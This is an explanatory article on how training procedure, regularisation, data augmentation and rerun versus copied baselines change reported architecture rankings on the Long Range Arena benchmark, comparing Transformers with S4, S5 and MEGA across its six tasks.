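# How training procedure can decide reported architecture rankings: regularisation, tuning and rerun baselines on long-sequence benchmarks

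## Architectures, training regimes and the Long Range Arena

A neural network's architecture is its structure, including its layers, how they connect, and how information moves between the positions of a sequence. Researchers who propose a new architecture usually support it with a table comparing their model's scores with those of existing models, called baselines, on a benchmark, which is a public set of tasks with fixed data. Each score also depends on the training regime, which is everything about a model's training apart from its architecture. The regime includes how the researchers treat the data, which objective and optimiser they use, how long they train, and how they limit overfitting (fitting the training examples in ways that do not carry over to new ones). If two models differ in both architecture and regime, a reader cannot tell from the table which difference produced the gap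 in their scores.

On the Long Range Arena (LRA) the effect was very large. LRA is a benchmark of six classification tasks on sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 elements. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020), in *Long Range Arena*, reported an average accuracy of 54.39% for the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, reported 86.09% for S4, a state space model (SSM). S4's average includes Path-X, the longest task, but the Transformer's leaves it out because every 2020 model stayed at chance on it. Over the other five tasks, the Transformer averaged 54.39% and S4 84.03%. Over all six, with the Transformer's Path-X score counted as 50% (chance), the averages are 53.66% and 86.09%. Either way the gap was about 30 percentage points ("points" from here on), and later papers cited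 the Transformer's low score as a reason to look for other architectures.

Two later papers closed the gap mainly by changing how they trained the Transformer, without adding recurrence or convolution. *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) kept the configuration of the 2020 Transformer but trained it to predict hidden or upcoming elements of the tasks' own inputs before training it on the labels. The Transformer's average rose to between 81% and 82%, and a larger version with a different positional encoding reached 86.21%. *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) used a Transformer with that same encoding, added standard measures against overfitting, and reached 85.69% on five tasks.

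### What a score depends on

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, a paper on image classification, write accuracy as a function of architecture, training setting and measurement noise. If one splits off the data and names the main source of noise, the formula becomes

score = f(a, r, d, s)

where a is the architecture, r the training regime, d the data and s the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. The function has no value until someone fills in r. A network with random weights performs at about chance whatever its structure, so an architecture has no score apart from a training procedure, and "the Transformer's accuracy on LRA" is shorthand for the accuracy of one Transformer after one particular course of training. Wightman and colleagues found published accuracies from 75.2% to 79.5% for a single image network, ResNet-50,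 on the ImageNet benchmark, and reached 80.4% with a recipe of their own.

This would do little harm if a change of regime shifted every architecture's score by the same amount, because the ranking would stay the same. Architecture and regime *interact* when the shifts differ, so that the gap f(a₁, r, d, s) − f(a₂, r, d, s) changes with r. Four of Amos and colleagues' averages over the six tasks clearly show an interaction.

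| | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on the tasks' own inputs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with rotary encoding | 74.28 | 86.21 | 11.93 |
| S4 | 86.09 | 86.75 | 0.66 |
| Gap | 11.81 | 0.54 | |

Pretraining added almost 12 points to the Transformer and less than one to S4. S4's lead therefore differs between the left and middle columns, though both measurements are valid. Pretraining accounts for only part of the recovery. Without it, the Transformer already scored 74.28%, some 20 points above the 2020 figure, with a larger model, rotary encoding and different code. Because positional encoding is part of the architecture, the recovery should not be credited entirely to training.

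Training every model with the same procedure can still favour one of them. Wightman and colleagues point out that the best procedure for one design may not be the best for another.

### Transformers, state space models and long convolutions

A Transformer moves information between positions by attention. Each position produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each query with every key, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Any position can therefore draw on any other in one step, and the content of the sequence determines how much. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. For 16,384 elements, it is about 268 million in each of the several attention "heads" that every layer runs in parallel. Attention alone ignores order, so a Transformer also needs a positional encoding. Many versions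 add a position vector to each input. Rotary encoding instead rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that their match reflects how far apart they are. Beyond this, the architecture has few inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others), so it has to learn even that neighbouring letters form words from data.

An SSM reads the sequence in order and keeps a running summary, the state. With input u, state x and output y at step k, it computes

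xₖ = A xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ,  yₖ = C xₖ

where training adjusts the matrices A, B and C. The state has a fixed size, so, as Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, explain, the cost grows only linearly with the length of the sequence. The difficulty lies in the repeated multiplication by A, which can make the influence of early inputs, and the training signal from them, vanish or explode. Gu and colleagues start A from a special matrix that lets the state retain the history of the input, and S4 is largely an efficient way of computing with that matrix.

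Expanding the recurrence gives yₖ = CB uₖ + CAB uₖ₋₁ + CA²B uₖ₋₂ + …. The weights CB, CAB, CA²B, … form a filter as long as the sequence, and a layer that slides such a filter along its input is a long convolution. S4 trains this way, using the fast Fourier transform to compute the result for all positions at once. A filter weight depends on the distance between two positions, not on their contents as an attention weight does. Researchers can also drop the SSM and let training set every filter weight freely. The SSM restricts the filter by generating all its weights from a handful of parameters, and the weights typically fade with distance.

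SSMs are also sensitive to settings such as the step size, which sets the time scale on which the state changes. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) reports that S4D-Lin, a simplified relative of S4, learned Path-X once the upper end of its step-size range was raised from 0.01 to 0.1, with no change to the model's structure. According to the paper's analysis, the task needs steps of at least 2/128, or about 0.016, which is above the usual range.

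### The six tasks

The set sizes below come from *State-Free Inference of State-Space Models* (2024). *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) describes the Path-X data set as identical to Pathfinder's except for image size.

| Task | Input | Label | Length | Training / validation / test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | Nested operations on digits | The result, 0 to 9 | Up to 2,000 | 96,000 / 2,000 / 2,000 |
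| Text | A film review, byte by byte | Positive or negative | Up to 4,000 | 25,000 / none / 25,000 |
| Retrieval | Two academic papers, byte by byte | Citation link or not | 4,000 each | 147,086 / 18,090 / 17,437 pairs |
| Image | A greyscale CIFAR-10 picture, pixel by pixel | One of ten classes | 1,024 | 45,000 / 5,000 / 10,000 |
| Pathfinder | A 32×32 drawing of dashed paths, pixel by pixel | Whether a path joins two marked points | 1,024 | 160,000 / 20,000 / 20,000 |
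| Path-X | The same at 128×128 | The same | 16,384 | As Pathfinder |

A short ListOps item might require the model to compute max(2, 6, min(4, 7)), so the label is 6. In Retrieval, the model has to compress each paper into a vector before comparing them. In Image, it receives each pixel as one of 256 unrelated symbols. The input doesn't indicate that brightness 127 is next to 128, or that the pixel directly below another one comes 32 places later.

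In the Text task, a film review of 4,000 bytes comes with a single yes-or-no label. The training set has 25,000 such labels, while the 2020 Transformer for the task has, by a rough count, 19 million weights in its six layers. The network must learn from these labels alone which bytes make up a word, which words carry an opinion, and how to weigh them against each other. Tay and colleagues mention that models without pretraining score in the high 80s on the same reviews split into words, and in the mid 60s on the reviews split into characters. The reviews and labels are the same, so the drop comes from the form of the input. With so little supervision per element, many rules fit the training set, and most of them fail on new examples. Which rule a model learns depends heavily on its inductive biases, or on whatever the training regime does to make up for missing ones. Miralles-González and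 colleagues explain the Transformer's poor scores this way, citing "very high-dimensional and insufficient data" combined with an expressive architecture whose biases suit the tasks badly.

### The 2020 comparison and its rules

Tay and colleagues built LRA to compare "efficient" Transformers, variants that avoid the quadratic cost of attention. Nearly every variant had been tested on a different set of tasks, and many papers confused the merits of an architecture with the benefits of pretraining. Tay and colleagues therefore excluded pretraining and avoided data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples. They also wanted a benchmark light enough for researchers without industrial computing resources. These reasons are sensible, but the resulting choices tie the benchmark to one regime, training from scratch, in which the model has to learn everything from the labels.

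Within each task, all models had the same number of layers, attention heads and dimensions. Tay and colleagues wrote that the space of possible settings was so large that a perfectly fair evaluation was almost impossible. On Image they did search extensively, then used the settings with the best average across all the models. On Text they trained at four input lengths and reported the best result. On Retrieval they trained for only 5,000 steps of 32 pairs, or 160,000 pairs in total, which is barely more than one pass through the training set. The Transformer scored 57.46% on that two-way task, perhaps as much because training ended early as because of any weakness of attention. The larger rotary Transformer that Amos and colleagues trained from scratch reached 82.31%.

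The original leaderboard held eleven models. A selection follows, with S4's later results in the last row and Path-X left out of every average.

| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird | 36.05 | 64.02 | 59.29 | 40.83 | 74.87 | 55.01 |
| Transformer | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 42.44 | 71.40 | 54.39 |
| Longformer | 35.63 | 62.85 | 56.89 | 42.22 | 69.71 | 53.46 |
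| Performer | 18.01 | 65.40 | 53.82 | 42.77 | 77.05 | 51.41 |
| Linear Transformer | 16.13 | 65.90 | 53.09 | 42.34 | 75.30 | 50.55 |
| Local attention | 15.82 | 52.98 | 53.39 | 41.46 | 66.63 | 46.06 |
| S4 (2021) | 59.60 | 86.82 | 90.90 | 88.65 | 94.20 | 84.03 |

BigBird, which replaces full attention with a sparse pattern, came first, 0.62 points ahead of the ordinary Transformer. Performer had the best Pathfinder score of the eleven models but fell behind on ListOps. Tay and colleagues warned that the "relative order of the models may change if we aggressively tune hyperparameters", the settings that researchers choose before training. Changing the setup also made a large difference on Image, where putting a small convolution in front of the Transformer raised its score from 42.44% to 75.32% and giving it the pixels' two-dimensional positions raised it to 61.72%. Tay and colleagues ruled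 out both changes because they defeated the purpose of the task.

An appendix to the Long Range Arena paper allows later papers to copy the results table unchanged if the new model keeps the same size, uses no pretraining and leaves the basic task setup alone. These conditions do not specify the learning rate, dropout or length of training. The code repository, Google Research's *Long-Range Arena*, has stricter rules. Direct comparison with the published results requires the default configuration and a parameter count within 10% of the base Transformer's. Anyone who changes the settings may not quote the leaderboard and should rerun the other models. The maintainers add that they "did not prioritize" hyperparameter searches and invite better configurations for existing models.

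Later papers reused the 2020 figures. Gu and colleagues reprinted them above their own result for S4, and both groups that later closed the Transformer's gap used them as the starting point. S4's figures also changed. The text of its paper still gives an average of 80.48% and a Path-X accuracy of 88%, while a nearby table gives 86.09% and 96.35%.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Google Research archived the Long Range Arena repository in February 2025, and the official leaderboard has not been updated since. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Flexformer* (2026), which introduces another efficient Transformer, uses it in its experiments. *WaveSSM* (2026) calls it "widely used" and reports beating S4 on four of the six tasks, though none of its variants could run on Path-X.

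Some recent work holds the training regime fixed and changes a single component. *LUNA* (2025) keeps the official optimiser, learning-rate schedule and regularisation and replaces only the attention module. *Preconditioned Attention* (2026) compares one efficient Transformer with a modified copy under an earlier paper's protocol. These comparisons isolate the component's effect, but only under the regime used. In *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs*, Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026) use LRA as a diagnostic rather than to rank architectures. They trained S4 with two to eight layers on a constant parameter budget, and accuracy rose from 85.34% to 96.73% on Pathfinder but barely changed on Retrieval.

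Old-style baselines also still appear in recent work. The LRA table in *FLARE* (2025) lists ordinary attention at an average of 57.47% over five tasks, although Amos and colleagues had brought a Transformer to about 85% on the same five almost two years earlier.

The benchmark now does little to separate well-trained models. *SeRpEnt* (2025) reports nine models whose average scores over ListOps, Text and Retrieval all fall between 79.04% and 81.01%. Its proposed addition raises the average for S5, a successor of S4, from 79.04% to 79.67%. Yet the original S5 results, as Miralles-González and colleagues quote them, average 80.91% on those three tasks, so the gap between the two S5 baselines is about three times the improvement.

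Miralles-González and colleagues urge caution with LRA results and call for the benchmark to be redesigned, partly because they doubt that its tasks require much long-range information. *Sessa* (2026) omits aggregate LRA scores, arguing that factors unrelated to long-context reasoning can confound them. It instead tests long-range behaviour on two synthetic tasks, with the optimiser, schedule, parameter count and number of training steps matched across models.

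## Baseline scores that change when they are rerun

The same model can have very different scores in different tables of LRA results. S4's average rose by 5.61 points between two versions of one paper, and the Transformer's score on Retrieval rose by about 20 points when other groups retrained it.

### Two sets of scores for S4

In an appendix, Gu and colleagues print S4's original and updated scores together.

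| Task | S4, original | S4, updated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 58.35 | 59.60 | +1.25 |
| Text | 76.02 | 86.82 | +10.80 |
| Retrieval | 87.09 | 90.90 | +3.81 |
| Image | 87.26 | 88.65 | +1.39 |
| Pathfinder | 86.05 | 94.20 | +8.15 |
| Path-X | 88.10 | 96.35 | +8.25 |
| Average | 80.48 | 86.09 | +5.61 |

Text, Pathfinder and Path-X account for four fifths of the gain. The updated scores have standard deviations of 0.13 points on Text and 0.25 on Pathfinder, so random variation between runs is far too small to explain the gain.

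The S4 paper describes the updated S4 as the same model with "only minor hyperparameter changes" and refers to a companion paper for the details. There, Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, mention "some differences in model architecture and hyperparameters". They list five:

- The original S4 layer was causal, meaning that each position received information only from earlier ones. The new layer joins two filters back to back, so information also arrives from later positions.
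- After the filter, each layer mixes its features. The original multiplied them by one matrix. The new version multiplies them by two and uses one result as a gate on the other, a design called a gated linear unit.
- The learning rate now falls along a cosine curve. Originally it dropped when the validation score stopped improving.
- Almost all tasks now use a weight decay of 0.05, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and no dropout, which switches off random units during training. The original runs had no weight decay on four of the six tasks.
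- Almost all tasks now use six layers with 256 features each.

The first two items change the network's architecture, while the schedule and the weight decay are part of the training regime.

On Text, the original network had four layers of 64 features and about 16,000 mixing weights. The new one has six layers of 256 features and the new gate, which bring the total to about 786,000 mixing weights, 48 times as many. The new run also makes about 50,000 updates instead of 10,000, at ten times the learning rate. These changes are hard to call minor, and they coincide with the largest gain in the table.

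Model size can't explain all of the improvement, though. The scores on Pathfinder and Path-X both rose by more than 8 points with the same depth, width and learning rate, and the Path-X model was trained for half as many epochs. The other changes were all made at once, so we can't tell from the two sets of scores how much each one contributed.

The companion paper also shows how the choice of S4 baseline can reverse a conclusion. It studies S4D, which simplifies S4 by keeping only a diagonal matrix A. Under the new recipe, S4 averages 86.09% and two versions of S4D average 85.50% and 84.89%, so the simplification lowers the average by 0.6 to 1.2 points. Compared with S4's original score, which is in the same table, S4D would appear to improve on S4 by 4.4 to 5.0 points. Gu and colleagues avoided this mistake by retraining S4 alongside S4D.

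They did not do the same for the Transformer. Its score stayed at the 2020 figure, so S4's lead grew from 26.82 to 32.43 points without any new evidence about attention.

### The Transformer on Retrieval

The Transformer's score changed most on Retrieval. In 2020 it scored 57.46% after training on 160,000 pairs, or 1.09 passes through the data. *FLARE* lists ordinary attention at 77.18% on the same task. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (Coser, Zollo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 77.6%, also starting from random weights and training only on labels.

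The run by Coser and colleagues is the better comparison because their network has the same dimensions as the 2020 one, with four layers, four attention heads, 128 features and a feed-forward width of 512. They trained it for 100 passes through the data, or about 14.7 million pairs, 92 times as many as in 2020. They also averaged the final layer over all positions, whereas Tay and colleagues read the answer from a special classification token. Finally, they reported the highest held-out accuracy reached during training, which somewhat overstates a model's accuracy. These last two differences seem unlikely to account for 20 points.

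A further experiment gives more reason to doubt that the 2020 score measured attention. Coser and colleagues froze all the attention weights at their random starting values and trained the rest of the network. Accuracy on Retrieval stayed at 78%. They then froze the feed-forward layers as well, training only the input layer, the normalisation weights and the output layer. This network still reached about 67%, nearly 10 points more than the fully trainable Transformer of 2020.

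The Text task serves as a rough control. Tay and colleagues trained on it for 20,000 steps of 32 reviews each, or nearly 26 passes through the training set. Their Transformer scored 64.27%, and later runs scored almost the same, with 64.93% in *FLARE* and 65.3% in the paper by Coser and colleagues. Different groups' results therefore agree to about a point on a task where the first run was reasonably long, but differ by 20 points where it was very short.

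Gu and colleagues trained S4 on Retrieval for 20 passes, about 2.9 million pairs, which is 18 times what the Transformer received. They also remark that their results "often keep improving with longer training times". Their table reports 90.90% for S4 and 57.46% for the Transformer. Judging by the later runs, the difference in training accounts for more than half of this 33-point gap.

### Five Transformers trained from scratch

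Five groups have published scores for a Transformer trained from scratch on the same five tasks. The table separates Retrieval from the other four because its scores vary the most.

| Reported by | Retrieval | Mean of the other four | Average of all five | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay and colleagues | 57.46 | 53.6 | 54.39 | The 2020 configuration |
| *FLARE* | 77.18 | 52.5 | 57.47 | Baseline for a new attention layer |
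| Coser and colleagues | 77.6 | 55.6 | 60.0 | Close to the 2020 sizes, 100 passes, best held-out accuracy |
| Miralles-González and colleagues | 85.34 | 59.9 | 64.98 | Rotary encoding, new hyperparameters |
| Amos and colleagues | 82.31 | 69.7 | 72.19 | Rotary encoding, larger model |

Across papers, the averages reported under this one architecture's name run from 54.39% to 72.19%. This range of 17.80 points is about twice the 8.95-point range among the eleven models on the original paper's leaderboard, which ran from 46.06% for local attention to 55.01% for BigBird.

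The five Transformers in that comparison are not identical. Two use rotary encoding, which is part of the architecture, and the last model in the table is larger than the first. Without the two rotary models, the other three still span 5.6 points. If local attention, which was only a simple baseline, is also removed from the leaderboard, the remaining ten models span 4.46 points. Scores then vary between reruns about as much as between the models the benchmark was supposed to compare, perhaps slightly more.

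The gains are also uneven across tasks, which a single average doesn't show. In *FLARE*, all of the Transformer's improvement over the 2020 average comes from Retrieval. It does slightly worse than the original on the other four tasks combined, mainly because Image fell from 42.44% to 38.02%. In the runs by Coser and colleagues, Retrieval accounts for about 70% of the improvement. Image rose to 49.9%, while Pathfinder fell from 71.40% to 67%.

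The two rotary models both fit the description "a Transformer with rotary encoding, trained from scratch", but their scores differ considerably. Amos and colleagues' model has an average score 7.2 points higher, or almost 10 points higher when Retrieval is excluded, while Miralles-González and colleagues' model scores 3 points higher on Retrieval. Miralles-González and colleagues attribute their improvement over the 2020 figures to rotary encoding "together with better hyperparameters", so their comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoding.

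Scores agree much more closely when a second group uses the first group's procedure. Coser and colleagues repeated the pretraining experiments of Amos and colleagues, using their code and similar settings. Their results came within 3 points of the originals on every task, and matched them to the nearest point on Text and Retrieval. This suggests that most of the disagreement in the table comes from identifiable differences in set-up. LRA results can be reproduced if the training procedure is specified along with the model.

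### Two ways of averaging

Even without a rerun, the 2020 Transformer has two published averages. Tay and colleagues reported 54.39%, which excludes Path-X. The S4 paper and its companion give 53.66% because they include Path-X at chance accuracy.

If a model averages m over the first five tasks and is at chance on Path-X, its average over six is

(5m + 50) / 6

The extra task moves every such model's average towards 50. The Transformer loses 0.73 points, while local attention, which was below 50, gains 0.65. The order of these models can change only if a table mixes the two conventions. BigBird is ahead of the Transformer under either convention, but its six-task average of 54.17% is lower than the Transformer's five-task average of 54.39%.

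How Path-X is counted in the average matters more once some models solve it. Over the first five tasks, S4D-Lin, a version of S4D, averages 84.07% and S4 averages 84.03%. Over all six, S4D-Lin falls 7.70 points behind, with 78.39% against 86.09% for S4, because it stayed at chance on Path-X. Later work on spectral bias found that S4D-Lin could learn Path-X after a change in the range of step sizes, so a six-task average can make one unsuitable setting look like a general weakness.

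### How copied rows travel

Most papers that introduce a model for LRA do not train all of its competitors. They copy some or all of the rows from earlier tables. To the eleven rows of 2020, Gu and colleagues added three later models with the scores "reported in the literature". The resulting table combines training runs from several groups, and its Retrieval column shows the joins:

| Model | Retrieval | Mean of the other four | Average of all five |
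|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2020) | 57.46 | 53.62 | 54.39 |
| Nyströmformer | 79.56 | 53.80 | 58.95 |
| Luna-256 | 79.29 | 56.73 | 61.24 |

Nyströmformer and Luna are both efficient variants of the Transformer, and Nyströmformer is designed to approximate ordinary attention. In this table it beats ordinary attention by 4.56 points. Nearly all of that lead comes from Retrieval, where the copied Transformer was trained for about one pass through the data. On the other four tasks, the two models differ by 0.18 points. Nyströmformer's lead shrinks to about 1.5 points against the Transformer in *FLARE*, and it trails the run by Coser and colleagues by about 1 point. Luna leads by 6.85 points, but almost two thirds of that comes from Retrieval, so its real advantage may be much smaller.

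The companion paper on S4D then reprinted the 2020 row. In it, Gu and colleagues write that their model is more than 30 points better than "the original Transformer". This is accurate because "original" identifies the run, but readers can easily drop that qualification when they repeat the claim. Reprinting the 2020 row is fair when the aim is to show how far it understated the Transformer's performance, as it is for Miralles-González and colleagues.

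Copying scores can also distort the reported history of a result. Miralles-González and colleagues write that S4 raised the best average on LRA from 59.37% to 86.09%. The first number is Luna's average over six tasks. The second is S4's updated score, obtained with the larger networks and other changes of the companion paper. When first published, S4 had raised the record to 80.48%. The S4 paper still describes the lead as more than 20 points, which matches the gap between S4's old score and Luna's. The same advance measures 21 points (old S4 against Luna), 27 (old S4 against the Transformer) or 32 (new S4 against the Transformer), depending on the rows compared.

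Old baseline scores can stay in results tables for years. On colour CIFAR-10, read pixel by pixel, the S4D paper lists a Transformer at 62.2% beside S4 at 91.80%. The Transformer's score comes from a paper published four years earlier, in 2018.

Such gaps influenced which architectures people went on to develop. Coser and colleagues credit S4's lead on LRA with drawing attention to state space models (SSMs). They trace a line from S4 and its successors, many of them developed on the benchmark, to Mamba, a later SSM for language modelling. *FLARE* mentions Mamba among the "top-performing LRA models", but its results table has no row for Mamba, so a reader cannot tell from the comparison what score this refers to or how it was obtained.

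### When copying is reasonable

One good reason to copy published baseline scores is that rerunning the baselines takes so much computing time. On the single A100 graphics processor that Coser and colleagues used, one pass through ListOps took about 19 minutes, so 100 passes take roughly 32 hours. They left out Path-X because their full procedure would have needed about 16 times as much computation there as on Pathfinder. From their timings, that would be about ten days for one model with one choice of settings. Many university groups lack the resources to rerun eleven baselines on six tasks.

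A shared set of scores also gives different papers a common reference. One team ran the 2020 models in one code base with matched model dimensions, so these rows may well be better for comparing BigBird with Longformer than a combination of newer runs from different laboratories. Copying scores can also prevent baselines from getting worse in a rerun, because people who propose a new model have little incentive to spend weeks improving competing models.

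Reruns sometimes make a baseline worse. Performer's score on Pathfinder falls from 77.05% to 53.83% in *FLARE*, which is close to guessing, while its score on ListOps rises from 18.01% to 35.90%. Across all the tasks the changes nearly cancel, and its average moves only from 51.41% to 51.54%. A reader who compared only the averages would conclude that the rerun had confirmed the original result. The linear attention model in the same table scores 9.86% on Image, slightly below the 10% that guessing would give, which looks like a failed run. Replacing that score with the 42.34% that the Linear Transformer reached in 2020 would raise the model's average from 47.97% to 54.47%.

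*FLARE* reran its main competitor, the Transformer, which made its result more informative. Its new attention layer averages 58.06%, 0.59 points above the rerun Transformer. Against the Transformer scores copied from 2020, the lead would have been 3.67 points, mostly from Retrieval.

Copying baseline scores is hardest to justify when the new model is trained differently from the old ones. LRA's conditions for reusing its table do not specify the length of training, so a paper can meet them and still compare a model trained for 20 passes over the data with one trained for a single pass. The copied scores also stay fixed while the competing model improves, as happened with S4 and the Transformer. Tay and colleagues, who foresaw part of this problem, called their results a starting point and hoped the paper would be a "living document" that other researchers would keep updating.

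Copying published scores can also hide differences in data. In the main experiments in *FLARE*, which concern physical simulations, the researchers' scores for one competitor, the Latent Neural Operator, did not match the published ones. Two earlier papers had used the same data set names for different data. One test set had 1,000 examples in one paper and 200 in the other, and another data set had different grid resolutions. The researchers retrained all the models on one version of the data. They left out a second competitor, Transolver++, because they could not reproduce its published numbers even with the official code.

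A baseline that runs without errors may still be far from its best. Gu and colleagues knew of no strong baselines for classifying raw audio recordings of 35 spoken words, so they trained four convolutional networks of their own. Three were adapted from well-known image networks, and the best of these reached 83.01% accuracy. The fourth was a generic network that they tuned for the task, and it reached 95.51%. S4 scored 96.08%, about 13 points above the best adapted network but only about half a point above the tuned one. S4's larger advantages over the tuned network were its size (307,000 parameters against 26.2 million) and its accuracy on recordings at half the sampling rate (91.32% against 7.26%).

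## Regularisation and data augmentation against overfitting

Some of the 2020 models nearly memorised the Image task's training set. Tay and colleagues list each model's training and test accuracy in an appendix. The Transformer reached 69.45% on the training images and 42.44% on the test images. Linformer, an efficient variant, did better than the Transformer on the training images (97.23%) but worse on the test images (38.56%).

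### Training and test accuracy on Image

| Model | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesizer | 97.31 | 41.61 | 55.70 |
| Linformer | 97.23 | 38.56 | 58.67 |
| Performer | 73.90 | 42.77 | 31.13 |
| Transformer | 69.45 | 42.44 | 27.01 |
| Sparse Transformer | 66.74 | 44.24 | 22.50 |
| Local attention | 63.19 | 41.46 | 21.73 |

Across all eleven models, training accuracy spans 34 points and test accuracy only 6, so large differences in how closely the models fitted the training pictures made little difference on new ones. The task is not especially hard, since a wide ResNet (a convolutional network) reaches 89.21% on the same greyscale pictures without data augmentation. Tay and colleagues write that they "extensively tried different regularization techniques on every single model", but they kept augmentation out of the benchmark, so those attempts presumably did not include it.

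Training adjusts a model's weights w to reduce the average loss over n labelled examples,

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f_w(xᵢ) is the model's output for example i, yᵢ is the correct label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. L depends only on the model's outputs for the training examples. An expressive model can represent many functions with the same low L, and these functions disagree about new inputs.

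On the Image task, the Transformer trains on 45,000 sequences of 1,024 symbols. If a picture of a ship shifts one pixel to the right, almost every position in the sequence holds a different symbol. A convolutional network computes the same features one pixel to the right, so most of what it learned from the first picture still applies. The 2020 Transformer learns a separate vector for each position and has no built-in way to relate the two pictures. It can reduce the loss L by relying on a few brightness values that happen to occur together in the training images of ships.

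Gu and colleagues isolated this effect by training small SSMs, with at most 100,000 parameters and no regularisation, to classify CIFAR-10 images pixel by pixel. The models differed in the starting values of the matrix A. When A was trainable, every model reached perfect training accuracy, but their validation accuracies differed by more than 15 percentage points.

The Transformer's training accuracy of 69.45% is too low for pure memorisation, which would bring it close to 100%. Researchers disagree about how much of its failure comes from overfitting and how much from poor optimisation, a question best discussed with the pretraining experiments.

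Researchers can discourage bad solutions by adding a penalty and minimising L(w) + λΩ(w), where Ω is large for the kind of weights they want to avoid and λ sets the penalty's strength. Weight decay works much like a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Researchers can also add a second training objective that uses the same network. Data augmentation replaces each xᵢ with T(xᵢ), where T is a random change that leaves the label correct. In *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025), a Transformer trained on 100 examples overfitted badly when given raw three-dimensional coordinates. When the researchers randomly rotated the same examples in every epoch (one pass through the data), the training and validation losses nearly coincided.

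### Measures for five tasks

Miralles-González and colleagues chose a measure to suit each kind of data. They left out Path-X because they lacked the computing resources, and ran each of the other experiments on a single consumer graphics card.

Training on the Image task used augmentations derived from AutoAugment, a published augmentation strategy for CIFAR-10, so the model received a different version of each picture from one epoch to the next.

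For **ListOps**, they shuffled the operands. The maximum, minimum, median and sum modulo 10 of a list do not depend on its order, so every operation in a nested expression allows a free reordering. An operation with k operands has k! orders, and the counts multiply. Tay and colleagues' example is

[MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0 [MEDIAN 1 5 8 9 2]]

The inner operations give 2 and 5, so the answer is 5. The six operands of MAX, two of which are themselves expressions, can be arranged in 6! = 720 orders, the two operands of MIN in 2! = 2, and the five operands of MEDIAN in 5! = 120. This gives 720 × 2 × 120 = 172,800 different sequences with the same answer. Training lasted at most 120 epochs, so the model was trained on only a tiny fraction of these sequences, but rarely on the same one twice. Shuffling can't produce a new combination of operations and digits, so the variety it adds is narrower than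 the count suggests.

LRA supplies three sets of **Pathfinder** drawings, which differ in the length of the paths and the number of distracting ones. Most researchers train only on the hardest set, but Miralles-González and colleagues trained on all three, with validation and test examples still from the hardest. They cut the number of epochs from 200 to 67 to keep the number of training steps about equal, so the model still processes about 32 million drawings, but each hard one appears a third as often. They preferred the extra data to augmentation because it gave better results. In their experience, the Transformer needed several passes over the hardest drawings and learned faster from the easier sets. This suggests that the easy drawings help with optimisation as well as overfitting. For augmentation, they recommend a few of the eight rotations and reflections of a square, which do not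 distort such small pictures.

For **Text** and **Retrieval**, they added a second objective. The model receives a corrupted version of the input and has to recover the original bytes as well as predict the label. The corruption covers 30% of the positions, a third of which receive random symbols and the rest a special mask symbol. The total loss is the plain sum

L = L_label + L_masked

A 4,000-byte review then provides its one label and about 1,200 masked positions to predict, chosen at random each time. To fill them in, the network has to learn how neighbouring bytes form words, which also helps it predict the label. Amos and colleagues used a similar objective in a separate phase before training on the labels. Training on both objectives at once saves computation and removes the risk that the second phase will destroy what the network learned in the first.

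### Results with and without the measures

Miralles-González and colleagues also trained their rotary Transformer without any of these measures.

| Task | Measure | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Altered pictures | 58.84 | 88.15 | 29.31 |
| Pathfinder | Two easier sets | 67.09 | 96.28 | 29.19 |
| Text | Masked prediction | 69.73 | 90.33 | 20.60 |
| ListOps | Shuffled operands | 43.90 | 62.90 | 19.00 |
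| Retrieval | Masked prediction | 85.34 | 90.80 | 5.46 |
| Average | | 64.98 | 85.69 | 20.71 |

The average rises by 20.71 points with the architecture unchanged. That is more than twice the range of the original leaderboard.

The size of the training set does not predict the gains. The gain on Pathfinder, which has 160,000 training examples, was as large as the gain on Image, which has 45,000. Text has 25,000 and showed a smaller gain than either. The Transformer was already doing well on Retrieval, so it had the least room to improve there.

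On ListOps, the measure helped with only some of the operations. Miralles-González and colleagues point out that a model can score about 36% by using only the outermost operation and answering 0 for a minimum, 9 for a maximum and 4 for a median. The 2020 Transformer scored 36.37%. A Transformer that scores about 63% does much better than this rule on those three operations, but is still at chance when the outermost operation is a sum modulo 10.

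The gain of 20.71 points probably overstates what the measures add to a well-tuned Transformer. The published settings include no dropout on any task. That is reasonable for a model trained on new variations of its data every epoch, but it leaves the comparison run with little protection against overfitting beyond weight decay. The rotary Transformer that Amos and colleagues trained from scratch averaged 72.19% on the same five tasks. The gain over that baseline is 13.50 points, though this comparison is also imperfect because the rotary Transformer was larger.

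### The same measures on MEGA, S4 and S5

Miralles-González and colleagues also applied the measures to three strong competitors: MEGA, S4 and S5. MEGA, which held the LRA record at the time, combines attention with a moving average whose weights shrink with distance.

| Model | Without the measures | With the measures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA | 86.25 | 85.15 | −1.10 |
| S5 | 85.21 | 84.61 | −0.60 |
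| S4 | 84.03 | 84.19 | +0.16 |
| Rotary Transformer | 64.98 | 85.69 | +20.71 |

The Transformer moves from last place, 19 points behind S4, to first. The gap between the best and worst of the four models falls from 21.27 points to 1.50. Miralles-González and colleagues conclude that the inductive biases of MEGA and the SSMs already made them data-efficient, so they had little left to gain.

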